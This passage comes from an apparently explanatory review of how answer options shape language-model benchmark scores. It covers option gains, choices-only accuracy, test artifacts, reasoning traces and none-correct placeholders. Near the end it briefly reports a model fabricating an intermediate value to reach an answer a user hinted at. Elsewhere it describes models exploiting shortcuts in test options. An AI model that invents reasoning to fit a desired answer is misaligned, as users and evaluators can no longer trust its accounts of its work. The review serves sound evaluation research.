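Other parts of the gap have nothing to do with shortcuts. When a problem asked for several quantities, the correct letter earned full credit even if the model's program got one of them wrong, so the test without options was more demanding. Writing a program also adds difficulty, but probably not much for strong models, which did about equally well with programs and prose on the researchers' own set of 436 problems.

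Results on the second set suggest that the 670 problems may still have flaws after the check of the keys. The researchers had screened the 436 problems for ambiguity, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved 97.6% of them without options. GPT-5.5 without reasoning solved 53.0% of the 670 older problems. This is not a clean comparison, because the problems and the settings both differ. Still, repeating the test with options on the screened set would be worthwhile, since vague stems and bad keys should be rare there.

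### Which models gain most?

The table only partly supports the idea that reasoning models gain more from options. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, gained 22 points, compared with 16 for V3. But DeepSeek-V4-flash gained the most, and it ran without reasoning. The ranking also depends on the measure. Qwen gained fewer points from the options than Gemini did, but after correction for guessing, it lost about half of its multiple-choice score without them, while Gemini lost about a third.

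Raw gaps can give the opposite impression, because weaker models have more questions to guess on. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* compared the formats on 850 pairs of answers to questions about the news. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without, depending on the grader. The gap was 22 points for GPT-4o mini, the weakest performer, but 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models ranked the same in both formats.

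In medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that twelve models scored an average of 31.3 points lower on 2,576 questions without the options. The drop was significant for all twelve, and models with medical training seemed to rely on the options more than general models did. The gap between small and large models was also smaller with the options than in free response.

Blind guessing could produce much of that last effect. With four options, guessing adds 15 points to the score of a model that knows 40% of the answers, but only 5 points if the model knows 80%. So options can raise the raw scores of weak models more, as in the medical study, even if strong models have the larger option gains, as Raman and colleagues found.

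### Video questions and late options

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure* rewinds video agents' runs and reveals the options late, to separate the options' effect on the search from their effect on the final choice. It covers six benchmarks and three agents: the proprietary Gaia and two published research systems, DVD and AVP.

The table shows Gaia's accuracy. In the free-response column, a grading model compared Gaia's answer with the text of the key, and an answer counted as correct if it scored at least 80 out of 100. For the next column, another model matched the same free answers to the options without seeing the video.

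| Benchmark | Options from the start | Free response | Free response matched to options | Options at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5% | 55.5% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| EgoSchema | 81.0% | 18.2% | 72.8% | 80.8% |
| LVBench | 82.3% | 58.7% | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| QBench-Video | 68.3% | 51.6% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Perception Test | 80.6% | 64.1% | 73.6% | 78.9% |
| Video-MME v2 | 67.8% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 66.6% |

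The raw gap on EgoSchema is misleading. Gaia's score fell by 63 points without options, but most of that drop came from the grader's high standard for free answers. When the second model matched the same answers, written without seeing the options, to the options, 72.8% matched the key. Matching is a low standard, since a vague answer earns full credit if it is closer to the key than to any distractor. Gaia's true accuracy without options is probably between the two scores.

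Matching recovered much less on Video-MME v2, where it raised the score from 41.6% to 47.2%, while letting Gaia choose at the last step raised it to 66.6%. Gaia still had its record of the video when it saw the options, so it could compare each one with what it had found. The matching model had only the written answer, and any answer it did not match to an option counted as wrong.

Across all three agents and six benchmarks, revealing the options only at the last step produced scores within 3.4 points of those with options from the start. For Gaia, it closed 79–100% of the gap with free response. The researchers conclude that most of the advantage comes from choosing the answer rather than from searching better. Revealing the options halfway affected the search slightly. Agents used a tool for finding clips in 10.1% of their next actions, up from 4.0%, and inspected individual frames less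 often. They did not stop sooner, and the part of the video they looked at did not typically shift.

These results seem to differ from those of Raman and colleagues, who found that scores stayed close to free response when models saw the options late. The reason may be that in their strictest condition the model had to choose at once, with a single letter. A video agent can compare the options with everything it has gathered, and may reason about them as it does so. Showing the options late prevents the agent from using them while it searches, but the agent can still eliminate options or guess when it answers.

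The free-response gap varied widely with the grading. Averaged over the video tests, it ranged from 13.0 to 42.2 points, depending on how good an answer had to be to count as correct. Two grading models gave the same answers scores that differed by up to 11.9 points. Repeating a grading run changed scores by less than a point, so these differences reflect grading standards, not random noise.

Faulty answer keys made less difference than in the atmospheric-science study. The video researchers had 34 annotators re-examine LVBench, and the answer key changed on 313 of 1,530 answerable questions. With the new key, Gaia's score rose from 82.2% to 86.3% when it saw the options, and from 66.9% to 70.5% when its free-form answers were matched to the options. The gap stayed at about 15 to 16 points.

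### When options lower the score

Options can also make a model do worse. Some of the smaller models that Raman and colleagues tested scored no higher with options than in free response, even though guessing alone should have raised their scores. The researchers warn against taking a small model's poor multiple-choice score as proof that it lacks the ability being tested. Multiple choice also requires a model to read a list, keep track of the letters and return the right one, and a weak model can fail at any of these steps.

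*LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared five models' multiple-choice and free-response answers to matched questions about long recordings. It set aside the 39% of cases where the free response was only partly right. In 19% of all cases, a model was right only with the options, and in 6% it was right only without them. On one summary question, all five models answered correctly in free response, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options.

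An option gain hides such reversals because it averages the options' helpful and harmful effects. The 3-point gain on GPQA could therefore mean that the options rarely mattered, or that they corrected many wrong answers and caused nearly as many new errors.

In medical triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care, seeing the options helps some models and hurts others. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tested models on 60 cases written in natural language. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 16.7 points higher when it answered in free text, while a Gemma model with 12 billion scored 10 points lower. A Qwen model scored 6.7 points lower, but with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

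Most of the small Gemma model's trouble was with neighbouring levels of urgency. When option C was correct, it chose C only 10% of the time, but two grading models rated its free-text advice as matching C 80% of the time. With options, it recommended too little urgency in 20 cases and too much in 7. In many of these cases it could give the right advice in its own words, so the multiple-choice score alone would overstate how often it misjudged how ill a patient was. When the researchers presented the cases in a structured form, the advantage of free text shrank to 5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

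## How much can be answered from the options alone?

A model can sometimes identify the key from the options alone, for instance when the key is much longer than the distractors or is the only true statement among the options. Otherwise, it needs the stem to test each option. It can't tell which of the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 solves an equation, for example, without seeing the equation. To find out how often the options are enough, researchers hide the stem and have a model choose from the options alone. Its score is the *choices-only accuracy*. A score above chance may point to an *artifact*, a regularity in the options that marks the key without testing the intended skill.

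The method comes from research on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, groups led by Adam Poliak and Suchin Gururangan trained models on only the second sentence of each pair. The models could still often classify the pair, because the second sentences contained artifacts, patterns that hinted at the correct label. For example, if writers often add "not" to write contradictions, a model can learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

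Later models could do something similar without any special training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) prompted four open models with 5 to 25 example lists of options with the keys marked, followed by a new list. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than a majority baseline, which always picks the letter that is most often correct. The largest gain was 33 points, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with four options per question. Llama 2 got 58.5% of the questions right without the stems. People wrote HellaSwag's keys and a language model wrote its distractors, so differences in style may have given the keys away.

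### What a trained classifier can find

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They used each benchmark's training set, or half of its test questions if it had none, and then tested the model on questions it had not seen. The last column of the table shows the results after the standard correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone | Corrected for guessing |
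|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |

MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and the classifier saw neither the images nor the stems.

The top two benchmarks were made to fix older ones. In the original TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, a solver could often find the correct answer by looking for the odd one out. The new version has only one wrong option per question, so there is no odd one out. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. Models without special training do worse on it when they see only the options, but the trained classifier did better on it than on HellaSwag, where it scored 87%.

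These scores measure how *separable* the keys are from the distractors, meaning how well the best possible rule could tell them apart. Suppose each question has two options, and 60% of keys are long but only 30% of distractors are. A solver picks the long option if there is just one, and otherwise guesses. The key is the only long option in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of questions. Both options are long or both are short in 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of questions, and guessing gets half of those right. The solver's accuracy is therefore 42% + 23% = 65%.

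Statisticians measure separability with the *total variation distance*. Each kind of text makes up some share of the keys and some share of the distractors, and the distance is half the sum of the differences between these shares. In the example, the difference is 0.3 for long options and 0.3 for short ones, so the distance is 0.3. The best accuracy from length alone is then ½ + 0.3/2, which is again 65%.

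To use this rule, a solver has to know that the correct answers in this benchmark tend to be long. The classifier can learn this from many lists of options with the correct answer marked, but a model that has never seen the benchmark's answers can only guess. From the options alone, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without training and 41% after training. The 23% score is the better guide to what a model does in an ordinary test.

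The accuracies that Chandak and colleagues report are a lower bound on the best score achievable from the options alone. The paper treats them as a lower bound on the share of questions a model can solve that way, but accuracy includes lucky guesses. On MMLU, for instance, guessing alone would account for 25 of the 39 percentage points.

Anyone who knows the facts can also separate one true statement from three false ones, even if the options have no superficial differences. Training on TruthfulQA may partly teach a model to pick the true statement, which is close to what the benchmark is for. Still, Chandak and colleagues also beat chance with DeBERTa, a much smaller and older kind of model, which suggests that some of the differences are shallow.

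Correct answers seem easier to separate from distractors when language models write the distractors. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the distractors that MMLU-Pro added to MMLU, and the corrected score rose from 0.19 on MMLU to 0.34 on MMLU-Pro. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a model, the classifier's accuracy was 61%.

### What models do with a bare list

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested three explanations for their results, the first of which was memory. They showed the models a question with four copies of the correct answer, labelled A to D, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could beat the baseline. They also tried blank options and no options. Across all these tests, the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin.

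The second explanation was that the models judged each option by itself, perhaps because some phrases sound correct anywhere. The researchers asked the models to label single options true or false, and converted the labels into a multiple-choice score. On ARC, a set of school science questions, and on MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw the whole list, so they must have gained something from comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two models did better with single options.

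The third possible explanation was that the models worked out the question from the options. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as choosing an option directly. The models were usually less accurate when given a random question from the same benchmark instead, so they were making some use of the questions they had written. The researchers then read a sample of Llama 2's questions for ARC. In 43 cases, Llama 2 had picked the correct option and written a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original.

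Newer models describe their approach in their traces. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. With only the options, all of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then classified the strategies in 180 ARC traces from three of the models:

- recalling a relevant fact
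- rejecting options that are false in themselves
- noticing a pattern, such as three non-renewable resources in a list of four
- inferring the missing question
- relying on a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

Traces with shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer on ARC, but no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU. When a model inferred a question and answered correctly, its question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, its question matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

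That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the low match rate among failures is almost guaranteed. A model that picks a distractor has usually written a question that the distractor answers correctly, and such a question can hardly mean the same as the original.

The 83% is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the inferred question led the model to the answer. A model might pick an option first and then generate a question to fit it. If that option happened to be correct, the other three would narrow the possible questions, and a match would be fairly likely. The models may also have partly memorized the original questions, since both benchmarks have been public for years. None of the inferred questions repeated an original word for word, but the researchers say they cannot rule out leakage.

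### A judges' exam without the questions

The most detailed test of newer models uses an exam taken by candidates for Ukraine's appellate courts. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, collected 11,990 of the exam's four-option questions with their official answers. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Ukrainian Civil Code can recognise the first as the Code's wording and reject the second without reading the question.

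Ovcharov showed each list of options to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in eight random orders. Haiku chose the right answer 38.3% of the time. Its correct answers were concentrated in certain questions. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, and random guessing would be expected to produce fewer than one such question. It got another 3,517 wrong every time.

Simple cues explain little of this. Always picking the longest option would score 27.8%. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the exact wording of each option. This method answered only 12.8% of the questions correctly, partly because it rarely singled out one option. Haiku seems to have picked out wording that sounds like real law, even when the correct option was not a quotation.

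One possible remedy is to delete the questions that a model can answer without the stem. Ovcharov removed those that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight, along with nine that had too few readable answers. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 questions, but GPT-5.6, which was not used to select them, scored 51.5%.

Interpreting such scores requires an allowance for favourite letters. Suppose a model picks letter j with frequency q_j, and j is the correct letter with frequency g_j. If the model ignores what the options say, its expected accuracy is

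q_A g_A + q_B g_B + q_C g_C + q_D g_D

Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time, and A was correct in 29% of the filtered questions. This habit alone would give it a score of 28.7%, and its actual score was 29.2%, so it gained almost nothing from the content of the options. The table compares several models on the filtered questions. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | Choices-only accuracy | Expected from letter habit | Excess (points) |
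|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

Ovcharov confirmed the pattern in another way, by placing the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn for 400 questions. When the correct answer is at A, a model that ignores content is right as often as it picks A, and the same holds for the other letters. Its four accuracies therefore add up to 100%, however strongly it prefers certain letters. Amazon's Nova Pro came close, at 108.5%. Sonnet's total was 142.7% and GPT-5.6's was 200.9%.

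The strong models might have memorized the exam, which has been online since July 2024. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it. Examiners invent distractors, so nobody can derive their wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so these models have probably seen some of the exam. But they were no better at answering those questions from the options alone than the others, so memorization doesn't seem to explain most of their success.

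GPT-5.6 and Sonnet lost their advantage entirely on LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams. In its 1,655 four-option questions, the options are references such as "i and iii", which point to statements in the stem. Without the stem, the options contain no legal content to recognise, and both models scored 22.8%. Ovcharov concludes that the form of the options matters more than the subject. Comparing two benchmarks is weak evidence for a general claim, but the explanation is convincing for LEXam. Ovcharov did not test lawyers on the Ukrainian options, so nobody knows whether they would do as well as GPT-5.6.

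### Does reasoning make a difference?

In an October 2025 version of their study, Raman and colleagues report that reasoning models are much better than non-reasoning models at choosing the right option without the stem. The weakest reasoning model they tested did better than the strongest non-reasoning model. The best reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance.

Raman and colleagues also compared options-only scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, correcting both for guessing. Nearly all the non-reasoning models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, and so did most reasoning models. But the reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the non-reasoning models did on MMLU. The researchers conclude that more and harder distractors are not a reliable defence, especially as models improve.

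Chandak and colleagues' classifier showed the opposite pattern, with a higher corrected score on MMLU-Pro, probably because it was trained on labeled examples. The distractors that GPT-4 Turbo wrote may share a style, and a classifier can learn to associate that style with wrong answers. A model without this training might detect two styles among the options but be unable to tell which one indicates the correct answer.

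*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* found a much weaker effect of reasoning. The researchers ran the same models with and without reasoning, in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With the stem, reasoning improved accuracy in most combinations (27 according to the paper's introduction, although its results section reports 25 significant improvements). Without the stem, reasoning helped in only 15. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made its traces longer but improved its choices-only accuracy only slightly.

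The two findings are compatible because the experiments compare different things. Raman and colleagues had every model, including the non-reasoning ones, write a chain of thought before choosing. Their result therefore shows that some models are better at this task than others, not that writing out the reasoning helps. Reasoning models may do better because of their special training or because developers built them on stronger models. In a small experiment for *Test-Time Reasoners*, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model in two ways. One taught it to give the right answer directly, and the other rewarded it for reasoning that led to the right answer. The second method gave little or no advantage without the stem, but that may not hold for larger models.

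Ovcharov concludes that reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for answering from the options alone. Sonnet 4.6 scored above chance while giving only a letter. DeepSeek R1 generated more than 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words) per question and scored at chance.

Reasoning could still help a model answer from the options alone. When Ovcharov told Sonnet to reason step by step, its choices-only accuracy on 400 questions rose from 34.3% to 38.8%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real gain of that size. With the stem, the same instruction raised Sonnet's accuracy from 73.8% to 80.5%. Without the stem, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6 points higher at its default reasoning level than at a low level, a statistically significant difference. Reasoning probably adds a few points for some models, but accuracy can differ by more than 20 points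 between models.

Reasoning can also mislead a model that sees the options without the question. Raman and colleagues added a placeholder to the option lists saying that none of the other options was correct, and made it the right answer a quarter of the time. Reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, compared with 30% for non-reasoning models. Their reasoning traces suggest that they treated the item as a trick question. With the placeholder, the reasoning models' lead shrank by more than half. This could be because the original correct answer was sometimes missing, but also because the reasoning models chose the placeholder too often.

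### Do models use the same cues when they see the stem?

A model that can pick the correct option without seeing the question may still rely on the question when it has it. Subtracting choices-only accuracy from the ordinary score therefore doesn't show how many questions the model solved properly. If a model scores 90% with the question and 50% without it, it may still have properly solved every question it got right in the full test.

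Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, looked for pairs of questions that could share the same two options. In their example, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is the correct answer to one of the questions. A model that ignores the question text and always prefers "the sun" gets one right and the other wrong, so it cannot beat 50%. They found 820 such questions in six commonsense benchmarks and tested 12 models on them.

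The 12 models kept nearly the same ranking on the paired questions. If some had owed their high ranks to cues in the options, they should have dropped. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. These values mean that about four or three of the 66 pairs, respectively, changed order.

This is good evidence that artifacts did not decide the ranking, but weaker evidence that they had no effect on the scores, because the ranking would also stay the same if every model's score fell by a similar amount. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

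*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical questions about images. Open models averaged 62.6% with the full question and 29.7% with only the options. To test whether length and specificity served as cues, the researchers edited the options in 306 questions whose key was noticeably longer or more specific than the distractors, reducing the difference. They left the stem and image unchanged, and the models apparently saw both. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones 2.9 points less often.

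The models thus tended to choose the distractors that had gained length or detail, as expected if they were using length as a cue. But a more detailed distractor may also be more medically convincing, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from a harder question. Removing other cues also lowered accuracy, by 3.5 points for conspicuous words such as "always" and by 4.8 points for phrases about location or direction.

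The effect was similarly small on Ovcharov's exam. For 197 questions, Ovcharov replaced the distractors with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. Sonnet's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, but its accuracy with the stem fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. Recognising real law had therefore helped Sonnet greatly without the stem but only slightly with it. However, the new distractors may have been easier to reject once the stem was visible, which would hide some of the loss.

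The reasoning traces suggest the same. When *Test-Time Reasoners* gave the models the stems as well as the options, shallow cues still appeared in some traces, but usually after the model had already solved the problem. In a question about a turtle's speed, for example, one model wrote that some of the options were too fast to be plausible.

SuperGPQA is a possible exception. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command R scored only slightly higher with the stem than without it. These models may have relied mostly on the options, or they may have got different questions right in the two conditions. With reasoning, the gap widened noticeably.

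The evidence so far suggests that artifacts add a few points on questions that contain them, which can matter when two models are close but is too little to reorder models that are far apart. Artifacts also account for only part of the benefit of seeing the options. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Raman and colleagues subtracted whatever a model could score above chance without the stem, and all but one of the models they tested this way still did better when they could see the options while reasoning. A choices-only test cannot detect strategies that require the stem, such as substituting an option into an equation.

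### Is it a flaw if a model infers the question?

Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. One solver might pick the can because it is the only drink container. Another might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, guess that the question is about recycling, and so pick the can. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) uses this example to argue that only the first solver has found a shortcut.

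In the BenchMarker toolkit, three strong models try to answer from the options alone and guess the question, and another model judges whether the guess matches the original. The toolkit flags a question only if the models find the correct answer but guess the wrong question. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human annotators on 82% of a test sample, while a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 64%. BenchMarker flagged 21% of the questions in one of the 12 benchmarks examined.

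The best argument for this view is that inferring a question takes knowledge. Someone who has never heard of recycling could not reconstruct the question from the four options. Someone who can reconstruct and answer it has shown at least as much understanding as the test requires. Students with partial knowledge make similar inferences. Deleting every question that a strong model can answer this way would remove good questions along with bad ones.

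Inferring the question from the options also has no role in an ordinary test, because the model can already see the question. *Test-Time Reasoners* found no such inference in traces written with the question in view. A model's success at inferring questions therefore doesn't suggest that its ordinary score is too high. A preference for the longest option could still affect that score, since a model can apply it whether or not it sees the question.

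Ovcharov argues that a model's score is evidence of competence only to the extent that the model needed the question to choose its answers. An exam for judges should test whether a candidate can find the rule that answers a particular problem. If three options misstate the law, a candidate can answer correctly by recognising the fourth as genuine, without connecting it to the problem. That takes legal knowledge, but less than a judge needs, because a judge in court isn't given one correct rule and three false ones to choose from.

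This objection is convincing for recognition but weaker for inference. A model that recognises genuine law may pick the familiar phrase without checking that it fits the question, even when the question is shown. Inferring the question saves no work once it is visible. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a model may recognise the key first and then write a question to match, and BenchMarker would then pass the item as sound. Asking a different question about the same options, as Balepur and Rudinger did, avoids this problem, because a model that only recognises a familiar phrase will get one of the two questions wrong.

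The distinction also affects how to interpret rising choices-only scores. If newer models do better without the stem because they have more knowledge and can infer more, a benchmark's choices-only accuracy can rise even though its questions haven't changed and its ordinary scores are as trustworthy as before.

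## When do options lead a model into false assumptions?

Anyone who writes a list of options implies that one of them is right. A model that takes this for granted will go wrong if the list is faulty. It can also go wrong with a sound list if it settles on a distractor and then assumes whatever would make that distractor right.

Suppose a jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the question is how much money the discount saved. The jacket cost $100 before the discount, so the answer is $20. But the options are $12, $16, $25 and $30. A model could arrive at $16 through any of four false assumptions:

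- One option must be right. The model works out $20, doesn't find it on the list, and picks $16 because it is closest.
- The question means whatever would make an option fit. The model decides that $80 must be the price before the discount, and 20% of 80 is 16.
- A false fact supports the option. The model states that shops calculate discounts from the final price.
- An intermediate value is whatever the option requires. The model writes that 80 ÷ 0.8 is 96, then subtracts 80.

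If the model picks the closest option, its trace at least contains the right answer. In the other three cases, the working leads neatly to $16, so a reader who doesn't check it will think the list of options was fine.

### Examples from real models

The easiest false assumption to find is that one option must be right. In the atmospheric-science study, some models wrote that their result was not on the list but chose an option anyway. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) gave models lists in which every option was wrong.

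The team asked GPT-4o mini which approach is recommended when cleaning with household bleach. The options were to leave the container open indoors so that the fumes circulate, or to mix the bleach with ammonia. Both are dangerous, and the model chose the open container. Its instructions allowed it to reply only with a letter, so we can't tell whether it would have called the advice sound.

Clear cases of a model reinterpreting a question it can see are harder to find. The models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* inferred questions from the options, but only because the researchers had hidden the stem. Reading a question in light of its options is also often reasonable. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, the theory-of-mind study, includes a question about why one child smiles at another while they watch other children play. A model that reasoned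 before seeing the options guessed that the smile might signal that they agree to go to the park. The options offered different explanations, such as a wish to make new friends. Nothing in the question rules out the model's guess, so the options supply part of the question's meaning.

For false facts, the same study gives a simplified example of faulty thinking, in which a model chooses a red basket because it "sounds plausible", although nothing in the story supports it. In a related test on English exam questions, *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) gave models a wrong option with a rationale for it and asked them to accept or reject the option. GPT-5 and Claude did notably worse at this than their ability to solve the questions would suggest, especially when the rationale was partly true. But the researchers put these rationales in the prompt, so the test shows that models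 can accept a bad argument for an option but doesn't measure how often they invent one.

GPT-4o made a harmless adjustment in the bedding question when it replaced its own total with the listed one. Researchers at Anthropic found a more serious case when they traced a model's internal computations. The model had made up an intermediate value to reach an answer that the user had hinted at.

### Replacing the right answer with a placeholder

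In STEER-ME, Raman and colleagues tested whether models detect that the correct answer is missing. They replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". When each question has k options, this *none-correct placeholder* replaces the correct answer in 1/k of the questions and an incorrect option in the rest.

The proportion keeps the test fair. If the placeholder replaced the key in half of all four-option questions, a model could score 50% by always choosing the placeholder. Under the 1/k rule, that strategy would score 25%, the same as guessing. A model that never chooses the placeholder gets at least a quarter of the questions wrong.

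The placeholder also gives the list a correct option again. A model that rules out the other three options can choose the placeholder by elimination, while still assuming that one of the options is correct.

On profit-maximization questions, accuracy fell by 20.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.1% for o1-preview and 11.2% for GPT-4o when the placeholder was correct. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but they are probably points, because the same passage describes a score of 27.1% as 2% away from random guessing. If GPT-4o started from its ordinary score of 33.2%, it fell to 22%, slightly below chance.

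A drop makes sense for a model that compares the profit at each option, since that comparison can't show that the best value is missing. But a model may also lose points because it is reluctant to choose the placeholder, regardless of what it has worked out. Results from 20 topics help separate these two explanations. The table shows how often each model chose the placeholder when the placeholder was the right answer and when it was wrong. The third column is calculated from the other two, assuming the placeholder was right in a quarter of the questions.

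| Model | Chose it when right | Chose it when wrong | Share of its placeholder choices that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78% | 9% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 30% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 9% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5% | 1% | 58% |

GPT-4o mini noticed that the correct answer was missing nearly as often as o1-preview did, but largely because it chose the placeholder so often. Claude 3 Haiku almost never chose it. The paper says the Anthropic models were seldom right when they chose the placeholder, but by its own figures they were right more than half the time. Their main problem was that they usually picked a listed answer when none was correct.

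In the October 2025 version of their later study, Raman and colleagues report similar figures for newer models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 chose the placeholder in 58% of the cases where the placeholder was correct, and 85% of its placeholder choices were correct. When a real answer was available, it wrongly chose the placeholder only 6% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model chooses the placeholder when its reasoning doesn't lead to another option, and not out of a general preference for it.

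That seems fair for this model, although it still chose a wrong answer in 42% of the cases where the right one was missing. The researchers add that most reasoning models follow the same pattern, but their figures support this claim less well. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, chose the placeholder in 36% of the cases where the placeholder was the right answer, and only 21% of its placeholder choices were correct.

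The study also had reasoning models work from the stem alone, then see a list with the placeholder and reason again. They scored 2 to 15 points lower than when they saw the ordinary options from the start. This comparison changes both the timing and the content of the options. The average may also hide an uneven effect. If a model's accuracy falls by 5 points overall, and the whole fall comes from the quarter of questions without a right answer, its accuracy on those questions has fallen by 20 points.

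Two other groups published placeholder tests in 2025. One, led by Zhi Rui Tam, tested 28 models on MMLU and found that performance dropped by 30–50% when "none of the above" was the right answer. The drop was about 15% in mathematics and 48% in business ethics. In mathematics, a model can work out the answer and check whether it is listed. Ethics questions often have several defensible answers, so when the best one is removed, the second best may still look right.

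The other group, led by Suhana Bedi, reported in *JAMA Network Open* that accuracy also fell when it replaced the correct answers to medical questions with a placeholder. Because the placeholder was the right answer in every altered question, a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. The drop could therefore reflect a bias against the placeholder, but not a bias toward it.

None of these tests covers the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence is the atmospheric-science study, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that models often chose the answer listed in the answer key even when that answer was wrong.

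A model that picks a listed answer when the placeholder is right may have assumed that the list was complete, or it may have made an ordinary mistake and found its wrong result among the distractors. A cleaner measure would count only the questions that the model answers correctly in free response. If it can derive the answer but picks a wrong option when that answer isn't listed, the list is a much more likely cause of the error.

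### Questions with no right answer at all

Góral and colleagues gave models two wrong options with no placeholder. For example, one question was 0 + 0, with 1 and 4 as the options. They instructed the model to respond solely with A or B. In one condition they also warned that the answer might not be listed, in another they added nothing, and in a third they told the model to choose an option regardless of correctness.

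A response counts as a success if it either points out that neither option is right or gives the correct answer. The table shows results on simple addition problems. The second column is a control in which one of the two options is right.

| Model | Accuracy with a right option | Success when warned | Success with no comment | Success when told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
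| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 100% | 39% | 42% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, aligned | 89% | 53% | 16% | 16% |

GPT-4o could do the additions, but it almost never objected when both options were wrong. The prompt told it to reply with A or B, and it did, so its replies don't show that it believed either answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected 99% of the time after a warning and almost never without one, so it could evidently tell that the options were wrong.

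Stronger evidence comes from another experiment, in which the researchers replaced the numbers with random nouns, such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time, while Llama 3.1 405B and the base Qwen2-Math model always refused. Presumably no model thinks that a noun can be the answer to a sum, so the models that picked one may simply have been obeying the instruction to choose, rather than falsely assuming that one of the options was correct.

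A model allowed to write only one letter can't object without disobeying its instruction. Changing the instruction made a large difference to some models. Llama 3.1 405B's success rate averaged 80% over six wordings, compared with 42.5% for the original wording, while Claude 3 Haiku's stayed below 1%. Scores also rose when the researchers left the instruction out, and rose sharply when they let models write a chain of thought.

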